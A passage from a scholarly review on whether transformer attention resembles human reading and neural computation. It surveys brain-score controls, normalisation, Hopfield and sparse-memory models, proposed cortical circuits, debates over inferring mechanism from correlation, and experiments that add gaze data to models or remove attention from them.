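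To see how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built predictors that contained no language. They gave each passage its own block of numbers, which changed smoothly from one sentence to the next and were unrelated to those of any other passage. With random splits, these predictors got a higher brain score than the largest GPT-2. They also accounted for 82 percent of what GPT-2 explained in one experiment and 63 percent in the other. When the researchers kept whole passages together, the ranking of GPT-2's layers nearly reversed, with the middle layers moving from worst to best.

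They then tested untrained GPT-2 with whole passages held out. A sentence's length and its position in the passage together predicted brain activity better than any combination that included the untrained model. After correction for multiple tests, adding the model didn't significantly improve the prediction at any point in the brain. An untrained network can still carry information about sentence length because one step in each layer turns numbers centred on zero into numbers with a positive average. When researchers sum the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence, these positive averages accumulate, so ten tokens give about twice the total of five.

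Length, position and fixed word vectors, which ignore context, explained most of trained GPT-2's score. Sentence structure and the meaning of words in context added a little. Attention would be needed only for this small addition, since it is how a transformer brings in context.

### Untrained attention and plain averaging

In *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) came to a more favourable view of untrained models. They built a small network from attention and a normalisation step, left its parameters random, and used it to predict five sets of brain recordings. The average correlation was 0.32. The largest GPT-2 reached 0.15 before training and 0.21 after. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters did better untrained (0.24) than trained (0.18).

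AlKhamissi and colleagues repeated Feghhi's controls and report that sentence length and position explained little of the variation compared with their models. But the two papers used different measures. Feghhi and colleagues added up GPT-2's vectors for all the tokens, which makes the result depend on sentence length. AlKhamissi and colleagues took the last token's vector and selected the 4,096 values that best distinguished sentences from lists of non-words. Sentence length could therefore explain Feghhi's scores without explaining AlKhamissi's.

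In the untrained network, the last token's vector alone predicted almost nothing about brain activity, but the score rose sharply once attention mixed in the earlier tokens. When AlKhamissi and colleagues replaced attention with a plain average of the tokens, the score was almost as high. A random network assigns each token a fixed random vector, so an average of these vectors is a rough record of which words the sentence contained. Brain activity also depends on the words, so a regression can learn the connection. Mixing the words together evidently helps predict brain activity, but favouring some words over others, which is the step attention is named after, adds little.

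AlKhamissi and colleagues propose that the brain's language regions may work like their network, as a general-purpose encoder that supplies features to other systems. Alternatively, the recordings may be too easy to predict. When the researchers scrambled the words or substituted random sentences of the same length, the scores dropped on some datasets but not all. If a score stays as high with a random sentence, it can't be measuring comprehension of the original.

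More heads also raised the untrained network's score, even though the number of predictors stayed at 4,096. An advantage of larger models could therefore come partly from their architecture rather than from what they learned about language. Models with random weights would be a useful control for Gao's study, provided that they have as many heads and layers as the trained models and are tested on the same held-out sentences.

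Sentence length could also play a part there. A sentence of five words has 10 word pairs and one of 20 words has 190. If a reader looks back twice in the short sentence and four times in the long one, that is 0.2 backward jumps per pair in the first and about 0.02 in the second. Attention per pair also falls in longer sentences, so even a model that spread its attention evenly would predict some of the variation, as with pooled reading times. Adding sentence length, the positions of the two words and the distance between them to the regression would show how much more of the variation the attention weights explain.

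## Whether neurons could compute transformer attention

Brain scores compare a model's internal representations with recordings of brain activity. Other researchers study whether neurons could compute transformer attention at all, from matching queries with keys to blending the values. Even if neurons could, they might not do so when people read, and far less research has examined whether they do.

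### Attention as a change in firing rates

Neuroscientists often use "attention" to mean a change in how strongly neurons respond. In a typical experiment, a monkey or a person stares at a central point while a cue indicates which of two stimuli off to the side matters. The image on the retina stays the same, so any change in a neuron's activity comes from covert attention. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, puts the usual increase in firing rate at 20 to 30 percent, with stronger effects in later visual areas.

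Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, explained many of these changes with a single formula. Each neuron *i* has a stimulus drive *E*, which is the response it would give without attention or suppression. Attention multiplies the drive by a gain *A*, and the model then divides the result by the pooled activity of many neurons:

$$R_i = \frac{A_i E_i}{\sigma + \sum_j s_{ij} A_j E_j}$$

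Here *s* is how much neuron *j* contributes to suppressing neuron *i*, and σ is a constant that determines how much contrast a stimulus needs to produce a strong response. Because the gain appears in both the numerator and the denominator, attending to one stimulus strengthens the response to it and increases the suppression of responses to other stimuli.

The formula reconciled findings that had seemed to conflict. In some experiments, attention multiplied a neuron's response by the same factor at every contrast. In others, it acted like an increase in contrast, which makes little difference once the response has levelled off. The formula produces either result, depending on the size of the stimulus and how widely attention spreads.

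The resemblance to softmax is easiest to see when two stimuli fall in the area that one neuron responds to. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* gives the response as

$$R = \frac{c_1 L_1 + c_2 L_2}{c_1 + c_2 + \sigma}$$

where *L* is the drive from each stimulus and *c* is its contrast. Suppose the drives are 60 and 10 spikes per second, both contrasts are 1 and σ is 0.2. The neuron fires at 32 spikes per second. If attention has the effect of doubling the first contrast, the rate rises to 41, and if it doubles the second instead, the rate falls to 25.

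Like an attention head, this neuron computes a weighted average. With attention on the first stimulus, the weights are 0.63 and 0.31. The remaining 0.06 is the weight on σ, which counts toward the total but adds nothing to the response, just like an attention sink with a value vector of zero.

The main mathematical difference is that softmax takes the exponential of each score before dividing by the sum. Plain division turns the scores 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 0.67, 0.33 and 0, while softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling all the scores doesn't change the weights from plain division, but it raises the first softmax weight to 0.87. Reynolds and Heeger used plain division in their simulations, although they note that fitting real recordings would require raising the drives to a higher power. That would give the strongest drives a larger share of the total, as the exponent γ does for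 the strongest activations in SWIFT.

Researchers have applied the normalisation model, or close variants of it, to several kinds of data. Lee and Maunsell (2009), in *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, found that their version accounted well for the responses of individual neurons. *hMT+ activity predicts the effect of spatial attention on surround suppression* used the model to explain brain scans and judgments of people watching moving patterns. *Behavioral engagement facilitates auditory neuron responses beyond their receptive fields* adapted it to hearing. The division in softmax therefore has a reasonably well-supported counterpart in the brain, at least in sensory processing.

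The rest of the calculation has less in common with this kind of attention. In the visual experiments, a goal determines what gets priority, and the control signal seems to come from prefrontal regions outside the visual areas. In a transformer, the tokens produce the weights themselves. Lindsay therefore sees self-attention as a way of building a good encoding of the input rather than of sharing out limited resources, and considers priming its closest psychological analogue. People recognise *doctor* faster after *hospital* than after *school*, because the earlier word changes how they process the later one. (The contrast is less sharp for recent decoders, since an instruction in the prompt can change the weights of the tokens after it.)

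An attention head also moves information, copying content from the position of *attorney* to the position of *complained*, whereas a gain change only makes a neuron respond more strongly to something already in view. By the time readers reach the verb, they are no longer looking at the noun, so a neural version of attention for reading needs a memory as well, and several proposals start from that requirement.

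### One Hopfield update is one attention step

In 1982 John Hopfield described a network that stores memories as patterns of activity and can recover one from a damaged or partial version. Starting from that version, the network changes its state step by step until it reaches a stored pattern. Each state has a number called its energy, and the memories lie at the low points, so retrieval resembles a ball rolling into the nearest valley. The original network can hold about 0.14 memories per unit if small errors are acceptable, or roughly nine in a network of 64 units.

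Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, gave the network continuous values and a new energy function, which lets the number of memories grow exponentially with the number of units. For stored patterns *k* and a current state ξ, the energy is

$$E(\xi) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_j e^{\beta\, k_j \cdot \xi} + \frac{1}{2}\,\xi\cdot\xi + \text{constant}$$

The first term is low when the state closely matches a stored pattern, and the second keeps the state from growing without limit. The constant β controls how strongly the best match dominates. Differentiating with respect to ξ gives the slope of the energy:

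$$\nabla E = \xi - \sum_j w_j k_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\beta\, k_j \cdot \xi}}{\sum_m e^{\beta\, k_m \cdot \xi}}$$

The weights *w* are a softmax, which comes from differentiating the logarithm. At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero, so the state there equals the weighted average of the stored patterns. The update rule moves the state to that average:

$$\xi^{\text{new}} = \sum_j w_j k_j$$

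To turn this into attention, let the state be a token's query *q*, let the stored patterns be the keys, and set β to 1/√*d*. The weights are then the ordinary attention weights. One difference remains, because the Hopfield network returns a blend of keys and a transformer returns a blend of values. If each value is its key multiplied by a matrix *M*, applying *M* to the result closes the gap:

$$\xi^{\text{new}} M = \sum_j w_j\, k_j M = \sum_j w_j v_j$$

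A real transformer computes its values directly from the token vectors, so the values don't have to be functions of the keys. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) states the match more narrowly, for a single attention head whose matrices leave the vectors unchanged.

A transformer also stops after one update, while a Hopfield network can continue. With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0 for *attorney*, *secretary* and *visitor*, the weight on *attorney* is 0.67 after the first update. If the three keys are perpendicular and each scores 5 when matched with itself, that weight rises to 0.85 after the second update and 0.96 after the third, as the network settles on *attorney*. If each key scored only 1 with itself, repeated updates would lead to an equal blend of all three. Ramsauer and colleagues found that heads in the first layers of transformers mostly average over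 all tokens, and that heads in higher layers average over some of them.

Letting the network settle resembles cue-based retrieval, in which a reader recovers one noun, more than a transformer's single step does. But the equivalence is between two sets of equations. Ramsauer and colleagues wanted better components for artificial networks, and they do not say which cells would compute the exponentials or do the division.

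### Sparse distributed memory and the cerebellum

Pentti Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, from 1988, approximates softmax without any cell computing an exponential. Every memory and every neuron has an address, which is a long string of zeros and ones. To store a memory, the system writes its content into all neurons whose addresses differ from the memory's address in at most a fixed number of places. To retrieve it, the system adds up the contents of all neurons within the same distance of the query. A memory's weight in the result is the number of neurons within that distance of both its address and the query.

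That number falls roughly exponentially as the two addresses diverge. Suppose that addresses have ten binary digits, that each of the 1,024 possible addresses has a neuron and that the distance limit is three. A memory whose address equals the query shares 176 neurons with it. The count is 92 with two mismatched digits, 50 with four and 20 with six. If *attorney*, *secretary* and *visitor* have two, four and six mismatched digits, their weights are 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12. Each neuron only responds or doesn't, depending on whether its address is close enough.

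Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, worked out when this procedure approximates transformer attention. The queries and keys must all have the same length, and β must suit the distance limit. In transformers trained with such queries and keys, they found learned β values between 10 and 25, within the range that works well for sparse distributed memory. Their indirect estimates of β for GPT-2 were largely consistent with this. These results come only from trained transformers, so they provide no evidence about brains.

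The biological argument is based on the anatomy of the cerebellum. Granule cells there could compare an input with their own addresses, and their long fibres could store memories in connections with thousands of Purkinje cells, which would add up the results. Climbing fibres, another set of inputs, would control the writing of memories. Bricken and Pehlevan acknowledge that the model leaves some things unexplained, such as how the two kinds of input would arrive at the right moments and how Purkinje cells can store time intervals. Another problem for the comparison with reading is that a transformer's keys and values come from the current text, while sparse distributed memory stores lasting memories. Bricken and Pehlevan suggest that sparse distributed memory corresponds better to the transformer's other main component, the small network that processes each position separately.

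### Memory in the hippocampus

The hippocampus, which is important for forming new memories, is another candidate. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in a particular place, and cells in a neighbouring region fire when it is at points on a regular grid. James Whittington and colleagues showed in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021) that a modified transformer develops similar patterns. They replaced the fixed codes for word position with codes that a recurrent network updates at every step, as an animal might keep track of its location while it moves.

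They base their case on a mathematical relationship between the modified transformer and existing models of the hippocampal formation, and explicitly not on the similar patterns. The argument is therefore only as strong as those models, which concern spatial navigation. Words in a sentence also have positions, but readers usually need to find a verb's subject whatever its position.

*Key-value memory in the brain* (2025), by Samuel Gershman and colleagues, proposes that the hippocampus stores keys and the neocortex stores values. A system that keeps the two apart can find a good match without recovering the content, which would explain why people often recognise a face without remembering anything about the person. Gershman and colleagues call these links speculative. They predict that repulsion, in which the representations of similar memories become less alike, should be reversible in a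 key-value memory, presumably because only the keys have changed and the content is intact. Nobody had tested this prediction when the paper was written.

### Astrocytes, brief synaptic changes and waves

Attention might also be computed at a smaller scale, with the help of astrocytes, brain cells that wrap around the connections between neurons and respond to activity there. Kozachkov, Kastanenka and Krotov (2023), in *Building transformers from neurons and astrocytes*, suggest that networks of neurons and astrocytes could perform the core computation of a transformer. An astrocyte in contact with many connections could supply the pooled total for the division and use it to adjust the strength of each connection. In a follow-up, *Neuron–astrocyte associative memory*, the equilibrium states of one version of the model approximate the output of self-attention. The follow-up also tests the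 model's memory in computer simulations. An obvious worry is that this mechanism is too slow for reading, since the calcium signals of astrocytes often last for seconds and a reader moves to a new fixation about four times a second.

*Short-term Hebbian learning can implement transformer-like attention* (Ellwood, 2024) describes a mechanism that uses only neurons. Keys and queries are sequences of electrical spikes. When the spikes arriving along an incoming fibre coincide with those of the receiving neuron, the connection between them briefly becomes much stronger. The fibre can then control the neuron for a moment and pass on its content. Each comparison takes place in a single spine, a tiny bump on the neuron's surface, so one query could be compared with hundreds of keys at once. That is few by the standards of current language models, but more than enough to cover the last few sentences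 a person has read. The scheme assumes that the brain can replay a distinct spike sequence for each earlier word at the moment the query arrives.

*Transformers and Cortical Waves* (2024) suggests that waves of activity travelling across the cortex could bring earlier context into present processing. If every word set off such a wave, the waves from older words would have travelled further, so the cortex's activity at a single moment could represent several recent words in order. This would help make earlier words available, but another mechanism would still have to compare the current word with each of them.

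### Two ways to build attention from cortex

The most detailed proposed circuits use the layered structure of the cortex, but they differ in where they place an attention head. *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits* (Granier and Senn, 2025) treats a whole cortical area as one head, made up of microcolumns, which are narrow vertical groups of about 100 neurons each. In this model, neurons in the upper layers receive a query on one set of branches and a key on another, and multiply the two. Their output controls how strongly neurons in the deeper layers respond to a value. The thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, supplies the input and adds up the results from different areas.

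Granier and Senn cite experiments that support several of these steps. For example, input to the upper branches of deep neurons multiplies their firing, and silencing upper-layer neurons with light changed how responsive deeper ones were. But the same findings could also support other theories of the cortex, and no experiment they cite shows the whole sequence.

Softmax itself looked too hard to build from neurons, so Granier and Senn replaced it with linear attention:

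$$w_{ij} = \frac{\phi(k_j)\cdot\phi(q_i)}{\sum_m \phi(k_m)\cdot\phi(q_i)}$$

The function φ only makes the numbers positive. The remaining step is division by pooled activity, the operation in Reynolds and Heeger's model, for which there is evidence. However, Bricken and Pehlevan cite results showing that transformers perform worse without softmax.

In *The neuroscience of transformers*, König and Negrello (2026) propose that a single cortical column implements an entire transformer block, with different groups of neurons acting as heads. Queries come from higher brain areas, keys from neighbouring columns, and values from the senses. These top-down queries give the circuit the goal-driven control that Lindsay found missing in self-attention, but they also make it less like a transformer, in which every token produces its own query. The proposal also treats a token as the momentary activity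 of a column rather than a representation of a single word. It would need considerable extension to explain how neurons link *complained* to *attorney*.

*Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* (2026) shows the individual connections in part of an attention head, but only for three tokens with keys of length two. The circuits that compare and normalise signals across tokens have yet to be worked out, even at that size.

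### Storing the words and learning the matches

A brain could search many memories at once, because one signal can reach thousands of connections. Keeping the memories separate and intact is harder. For every token it has processed, the smallest GPT-2 stores 12 keys and 12 values in each of its 12 layers. Each key or value consists of 64 numbers, which makes 18,432 numbers per token. After 500 tokens, the model holds 9.2 million numbers, all unchanged since they were stored.

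Granier and Senn's circuit needs a microcolumn for every pair of tokens, so a 20-word sentence takes 400 microcolumns, or about 40,000 neurons, per attention head. A 1,000-word text would take about 100 million neurons per head, roughly ten times as many as the entire mouse cortex has. A brain would need fewer if it kept only a few recent words, or if it stored many memories in the same neurons, as sparse distributed memory does. Shared storage causes interference between memories, which is undesirable in an engineered system but makes the model more realistic, because human readers also experience interference.

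A transformer also applies the same three matrices at every position. A neural circuit that processed all positions at once would need a separate set of connections for each position, all with the same strengths. Reading may partly avoid this problem because readers look directly at most words one at a time. The same neurons could then compute each word's key in turn, and the brain would have to store only the results.

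Transformers are trained by backpropagation, which compares the network's output with the correct answer and passes the error back through every layer to adjust all the matrices together. König and Negrello note that the brain has no known mechanism that does this globally. They suggest that neurons could learn values from sensory input and matches from signals that arrive at the same time, but they have no working model of either.

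Granier and Senn calculated how each connection in their circuit would have to change. The rule is simple enough for individual connections to carry out only if the division is removed and each microcolumn has its own connection strengths. But the division is the step best supported by recordings, and even the simplified rule requires an error signal from the output.

This objection is about how a brain could acquire attention, so it doesn't rule out a circuit that learned in another way. But a memory with badly chosen keys and queries retrieves the wrong words, so a theory of reading would still have to explain how people come to have good keys and queries.

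### What a test on readers would need

Of the works discussed here, only those on the normalisation model fit a complete formula for attention to neural recordings, and those recordings come from studies of vision and hearing. None of the proposed circuits is based on recordings of people reading.

König and Negrello make falsifiable predictions. In their circuit, signs of a match between query and key should come first, then inhibition, and only then a change in how strongly the value gets through. They also suggest testing people on a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning while the cards stay the same. Disturbing the query pathway should make it hard to switch rules, while disturbing the key pathway should leave the rule intact but make it hard to match the cards.

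An experiment could test whether the brain blends matching words during reading or chooses one. Suppose that *attorney* and *secretary* both match the cues of *complained*, with weights of 0.67 and 0.33. If the brain blends them as a transformer does, activity at the verb should contain traces of both nouns in those proportions every time someone reads the sentence. If readers retrieve one noun at a time, two thirds of the readings should show only *attorney* and the rest only *secretary*. The two patterns look the same when averaged over many readings, so researchers would have to identify the nouns in single readings. The fMRI signal is too slow to isolate the moment at the verb, so the experiment would probably need electrodes inside the skull, which some epilepsy patients have for medical reasons. Finding one noun at a time would count against a single attention step, but not against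 a Hopfield network that keeps updating until it settles on one noun.

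## What a resemblance would show about the brain

Someone who calls transformer attention "biologically relevant" could be making any of four claims. The most modest is that numbers from the model predict human data, such as reading times, on texts the researchers didn't use for fitting. The other three correspond to Marr's levels. The model might solve the same problem as a reader, such as answering a question about a passage, and favour the words that help. It might use the same algorithm, such as comparing the current word's cues with the features of all earlier words and combining whatever matches. Or it might have a similar physical implementation, with parts that play the roles of particular neurons and connections.

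Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the others. For example, a word-frequency list predicts reading times but doesn't solve any problem. Two areas of the cortex can also have nearly the same cells and wiring but do different jobs.

To find out whether two systems share an algorithm, it helps to compare their errors and timing as well as their results. Two methods of sorting cards produce the same sorted deck, but when the deck doubles, one may take four times as long and the other only slightly more than twice as long. The mistakes readers make when they have to work out which of two nouns goes with a verb are evidence of this kind. The time they spend looking at each word of an ordinary text is much less specific evidence, because many different processes can lengthen it.

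### From matching scores to a shared cause

The argument behind the study of 800 exam questions goes further than most. Written out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A transformer trained for a reading task gives some words more attention than others.
2. People who do the same task spend more time on roughly the same words.
3. Therefore, optimisation for the task explains both patterns.

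The conclusion needs a further premise, that nothing else the reader and the model have in common would produce the match.

Zou and colleagues make a claim about the problem that human attention solves, not about how the brain solves it. They write that attention in neural networks "certainly deviates from the human attention mechanism" in its algorithms and implementation, and they use it only to study the principle that determines where people's attention goes. According to their title, human attention "relies on task optimization", but in the discussion they call optimisation "a potential cause". They also concede that human-like attention "may not be a unique solution" to the reading task, since different models could solve it with different algorithms, only some of which might distribute attention as people do.

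This concession weakens the argument considerably. Suppose that ten patterns of attention would let a reader do equally well on the exam. Two systems that each picked one at random would agree only one time in ten. If people and transformers agree more often than that, something besides the task must be responsible. They might use similar algorithms, or they might just respond to the same properties of words.

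### Slow words and selected words

One reviewer told Zou and colleagues that gaze duration and total reading time mainly reflect how long people need to process a word. The reviewer therefore doubted that the model's attention and the reader's were similar even in the problem they solve. Time spent on a word may indicate its difficulty rather than its importance. For example, a reader may spend 400 milliseconds on *phlegm* because the spelling is odd and skip *not*, although *not* reverses the meaning of the sentence.

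Zou and colleagues replied that learning to predict words makes a model sensitive to surprisal, and that long words score higher because of how the model splits them. They may well be right, but they concede much of the objection, because people look longer at long words for a different reason.

The objection is weaker when only the task changes, because extra time on a word that has become relevant probably reflects priority rather than difficulty. In the exam study, relevance mainly affected how often readers returned to a word. Going back is a choice of where to look, so rereading measures selection better than gaze duration does. Zou and colleagues used the models' attention to predict total reading time, which combines gaze duration and rereading.

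On film reviews, the word-frequency list matched reading times about as well as BERT's attention flow did, so if a match were sufficient, the list would have an equal claim to biological relevance. One could also require a model to be able to do the task, which the list can't. But the list combined with a program that answers exam questions by other means would meet both requirements, even though the two abilities were unrelated. The argument needs evidence that a model's attention matches gaze because of what that attention does for the task. The improvement from fine-tuning on local questions is evidence of this kind, unlike a correlation from ordinary reading.

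### Reading while thinking of something else

If reading times depend on attention to the text, their usual pattern should change when the reader's mind wanders. To test this, Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler (2010), in *Eye Movements During Mindless Reading*, had four students read all of *Sense and Sensibility* in 12 to 15 one-hour sessions. The students pressed a key whenever they noticed that their minds had wandered, which happened 8 to 36 times per person. Every two to four minutes, a prompt also asked whether their minds had been wandering, and they said yes about 9 percent of the time.

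The students' eyes kept moving along the lines during these lapses, but their fixations tended to be longer. In the 2.5 seconds before they noticed a lapse themselves, they fixated fewer words, made fewer backward saccades and looked away from the text more often than in normal reading. Word length and frequency significantly affected gaze duration in normal reading, but not in the 2.5 seconds before a student noticed a lapse or a prompt caught it. Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler conclude that thinking about the text normally helps determine when the eyes move on.

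Franklin, Schooler and Smallwood (2011) describe the effects of word length and frequency as weaker before such lapses, not absent, which is the safer interpretation. The prompts yielded about 550 stretches of normal reading but only 53 of mindless reading, so an effect of the same size would be much harder to detect in the mindless ones. Over the full two minutes before a prompt, the estimated effects on gaze duration were larger when the reader's mind had wandered, though those two minutes may well include some attentive reading.

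The change in fixations during mindless reading supports using reading times as a sign of mental processing. But if word length and frequency still influence the eye movements of someone whose mind is wandering, transformer attention scores that follow length and frequency will still partly match that person's reading times. Researchers could measure the match separately for attentive and mindless reading. If it hardly dropped in mindless reading, it would have little to do with understanding the text.

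### Two clocks with the same face

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) find that researchers often write as if a model does what humans do whenever it correlates with human data. If that rule were true, it would be valid to infer from a good fit that a model does what humans do, but Guest and Martin think nobody explicitly believes the rule about anything as complex as the brain. The sensible rule is the reverse, that a model which does what humans do should correlate with human data. Using this reversed rule to infer from a correlation that a model does what humans do is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Similarly, rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because a cleaning truck may have passed.

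Their main illustration is a pair of mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Both keep good time, but nobody could learn how the clockwork one works by opening the digital one. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, meaning that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A good fit is therefore necessary for a correct model but not sufficient.

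*Generative Models for Network Neuroscience* (2017) makes the same distinction in a neighbouring field. It treats a rule that reproduces the structure of a brain network as a possible mechanism, because the match does not show that the rule is the actual one. One scaling pattern found in brain networks also occurs in computer circuits, transport systems and blood vessels, which came about in very different ways.

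Guest and Martin also note that researchers tend not to apply the rule when a model fails. Tiny pixel changes to a photograph can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon, a mistake no person would make. Researchers then usually conclude that the model needs improvement, not that its earlier agreement with people meant little. Researchers studying gaze have treated failures similarly. When attention in a model's last layer failed to match reading times, they tried other layers and other scores. That was reasonable, but if a failed match is hardly evidence against a shared mechanism, a successful match can't be strong evidence for one.

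They also criticize the word "plausible". Researchers don't yet agree on what the brain's mechanisms are, so they have no standard for calling one model more biologically plausible than another. The criticism applies to Zou and colleagues, who suggest using their data to test the biological plausibility of other language models. Such a test would measure how closely a model's attention resembles human gaze, and a model could do well on it while using a quite different algorithm from the brain's.

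Guest and Martin advise researchers to name the property of a network that is supposed to explain the brain. This advice is useful here because "attention" can mean only that some inputs get more weight than others, which is true of every brain. A more specific claim is that readers compare a verb's cues with all earlier words at once and then blend the matching words instead of choosing one. That claim could be false, so evidence for it would be more informative.

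### Comparing explanations

The obvious defence is that scientists seldom deduce theories from data. Instead, they use inference to the best explanation, comparing the available explanations and preferring the one that best accounts for the evidence. A successful prediction never proves a theory, but it can favour it over its rivals. Guest and Martin don't recommend deductive rules for such problems either. Their criticism applies most clearly to papers that infer a mechanism directly from a correlation without considering rival explanations.

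Probability theory gives the defence a precise form. Let *T* be the account that task optimisation causes the match, *S* the account that both sides merely respond to the same text features, and *m* the observed match. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid m)}{P(S \mid m)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(m \mid T)}{P(m \mid S)}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly the evidence favours one account over the other. Suppose the two accounts are equally likely at first and are the only candidates. If a match in ordinary reading has a probability of 0.9 under *T* and 0.8 under *S*, observing it raises the probability of *T* only from 50 to 53 percent. Now suppose fine-tuning improves the match only when readers know the question. If this result has a probability of 0.6 under *T* and 0.1 under *S*, observing it raises the probability of *T* from 50 to 86 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show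 why a small improvement in a condition where the two accounts predict different results can be stronger evidence than a high correlation.

*The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2023) gives a broader defence of neural networks as models of the brain, drawing on the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Lakatos held that scientists work within programmes, each with a core of assumptions that they don't question from inside and a belt of hypotheses that they test and revise. Applied to neural networks, this means judging the whole programme by its progress over time, not by whether any current model is true. Repairing a model that mistakes pandas for gibbons is then legitimate, provided the repairs lead to new predictions that succeed. Moving from the last layer to the first raised the correlations with gaze, but by itself led to no new predictions about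 readers.

A stricter comparison can also make a good fit more informative. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) compares a model's responses with brain recordings after applying only the kinds of transformation needed to map one individual's brain onto another's, and it requires the mapping to work in both directions. In tests on simulated networks, mice and people, the method predicted neural activity accurately and detected details of the mechanism, such as the rule by which a unit turns its input into output.

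These results show that prediction and explanation don't always conflict. In *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, Chirimuuta had argued from two case studies that networks which predict the brain more accurately give scientists less understanding of it. Even if one model can both predict and explain, success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, a philosophical paper, treats prediction and explanation as distinct projects even when scientists pursue them together.

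For reading, the same principle would restrict how researchers combine attention heads. Correcting for overall speed might remove much of the difference between two people's reading times. A regression that mixes 144 heads, possibly with negative coefficients, allows much more adjustment. If researchers allowed a model only as much adjustment as they need between two readers, a good match would be harder to get and would be stronger evidence of a resemblance.

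Inference to the best explanation also requires a list of rivals. There are at least four accounts of what readers and transformers might have in common:

| Account | Why attention and reading would match | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Selection under limits | Neither can give every word full weight | A better match when readers are short of time and when the model has to pay for each word it uses |
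| Task optimisation | Both favour the words that help with the task | A new task shifts gaze and attention towards the same words |
| Memory retrieval | Both find earlier words by matching cues with features | Similar words in memory make attention more diffuse and retrieval harder at the same points in a sentence |
| Shared text statistics | Both respond to length, frequency and surprisal | No match remains after full controls for these features, and simple word lists do about as well as attention |

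More than one of these accounts can be true. Hahn and Keller's model, for example, combines limits with optimisation by penalising each word it reads. Correlations from ordinary reading do little to separate the accounts, because informative words tend to be long and rare, and selection, optimisation and text statistics all predict that readers will look at such words for longer.

It is especially hard to tell whether attention results from limited resources or from optimisation for the task. Zou and colleagues describe limited resources as the traditional explanation. The optimisation account is more recent and is meant to apply even when resources are not clearly scarce. To help separate the two, researchers could give readers as much time as they want and pay them only for correct answers. If readers select words only because time is short, the question should then have much less influence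 on where they look. If selection also helps with the task in other ways, such as by keeping irrelevant details from interfering, readers should still favour the relevant words.

Another difficulty for the account based on limits is that transformers aren't short of time. The account can explain the match only if the fixed total of the attention weights affects a model much as a shortage of time affects a reader.

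### Adding gaze to a model's attention

Correlations can't show what would happen if attention were different, so some researchers have changed the models. These interventions can show how a model works, but *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers ultimately need evidence from outside the model to establish what its mechanisms show about the world.

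Some interventions make a model's attention more like human gaze. According to the review *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025), some teams multiply a model's word vectors by gaze values, while others multiply the attention scores in selected layers by human-like weights. Researchers usually do this to build a better product, not to develop a theory of reading. For instance, *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) builds on a method that feeds artificially predicted gaze to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

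In *Eye-Tracking Features Masking Transformer Attention in Question-Answering Tasks*, Zhang and Hollenstein (2024) added reading times to the attention scores of BERT and ALBERT while fine-tuning the models to find answers in a text. They used either first fixation duration or total reading time, each scaled in three ways. The table shows average accuracy over five runs for the best version of each model.

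| Model | Source of gaze data | Without gaze | With gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | Human readers | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| BERT | Human readers | 77.9% | 78.7% |
| ALBERT | Predicted by a model | 82.1% | 82.5% |
| BERT | Predicted by a model | 79.7% | 80.1% |

The largest improvement amounts to five more correct answers on about 410 test questions. With human gaze, the standard deviation between runs was 1.6 points for ALBERT and 2.1 for BERT, both larger than the improvements. Choosing the best of six versions also favours the models with gaze.

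In a pilot test by Zhang and Hollenstein, ALBERT answered only 2 percent of the questions correctly when the gaze values were at their largest scale. Accuracy was highest, at 81.3 percent, when the values were 10,000 times smaller. So human reading times can adjust the model's attention slightly, but they can't replace it. Making the values ten times smaller again reduced accuracy to 74.9 percent, which is odd because a weaker influence should bring the model closer to its normal state. Chance differences between training runs may explain the drop, and if they can be that large, an improvement of one point is very weak evidence that gaze data helps.

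If adding gaze data greatly improved a model, that would only confirm what Malmaud, Levy and Berzak found in 2020, that gaze contains information a model can use. It would not show that the brain computes attention as a transformer does. If the model's attention already closely resembled gaze, adding gaze data should change little, so either a large or a small improvement would be consistent with a resemblance.

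### Removing attention

*Attention, not scale, drives human-AI alignment in multimodal language prediction* (Kewenig, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) took the opposite approach and compared models with and without attention. It studied film clips with speech, not reading. In the main experiment, 200 people watched 100 six-second clips and rated how relevant each one was for predicting a particular next word. The models included several versions of CLIP, which matches images with text. The average correlation with people's ratings was 0.22 for versions that processed images with a transformer and 0.15 for versions with an older type of image network.

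Both kinds of CLIP process the text with a transformer, and the older image network also ends with an attention step, so the two models differ in how much attention they use, not in whether they use it.

In a more direct test, Kewenig and colleagues changed the attention weights in one of the image transformers, either making them all equal or shuffling them among regions of the image. With the learned weights, the model was more confident about words that people rated higher (slope 0.063). Both changes reversed this relation (slope about −0.13). The researchers conclude that agreement with people depends on what the model has learned to attend to.

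That is true of this model, but the rest of the network had learned to work with the original weights. Changing them may simply have broken the network, as scrambling another component might have. Training a model with equal weights from the start would be a fairer test.

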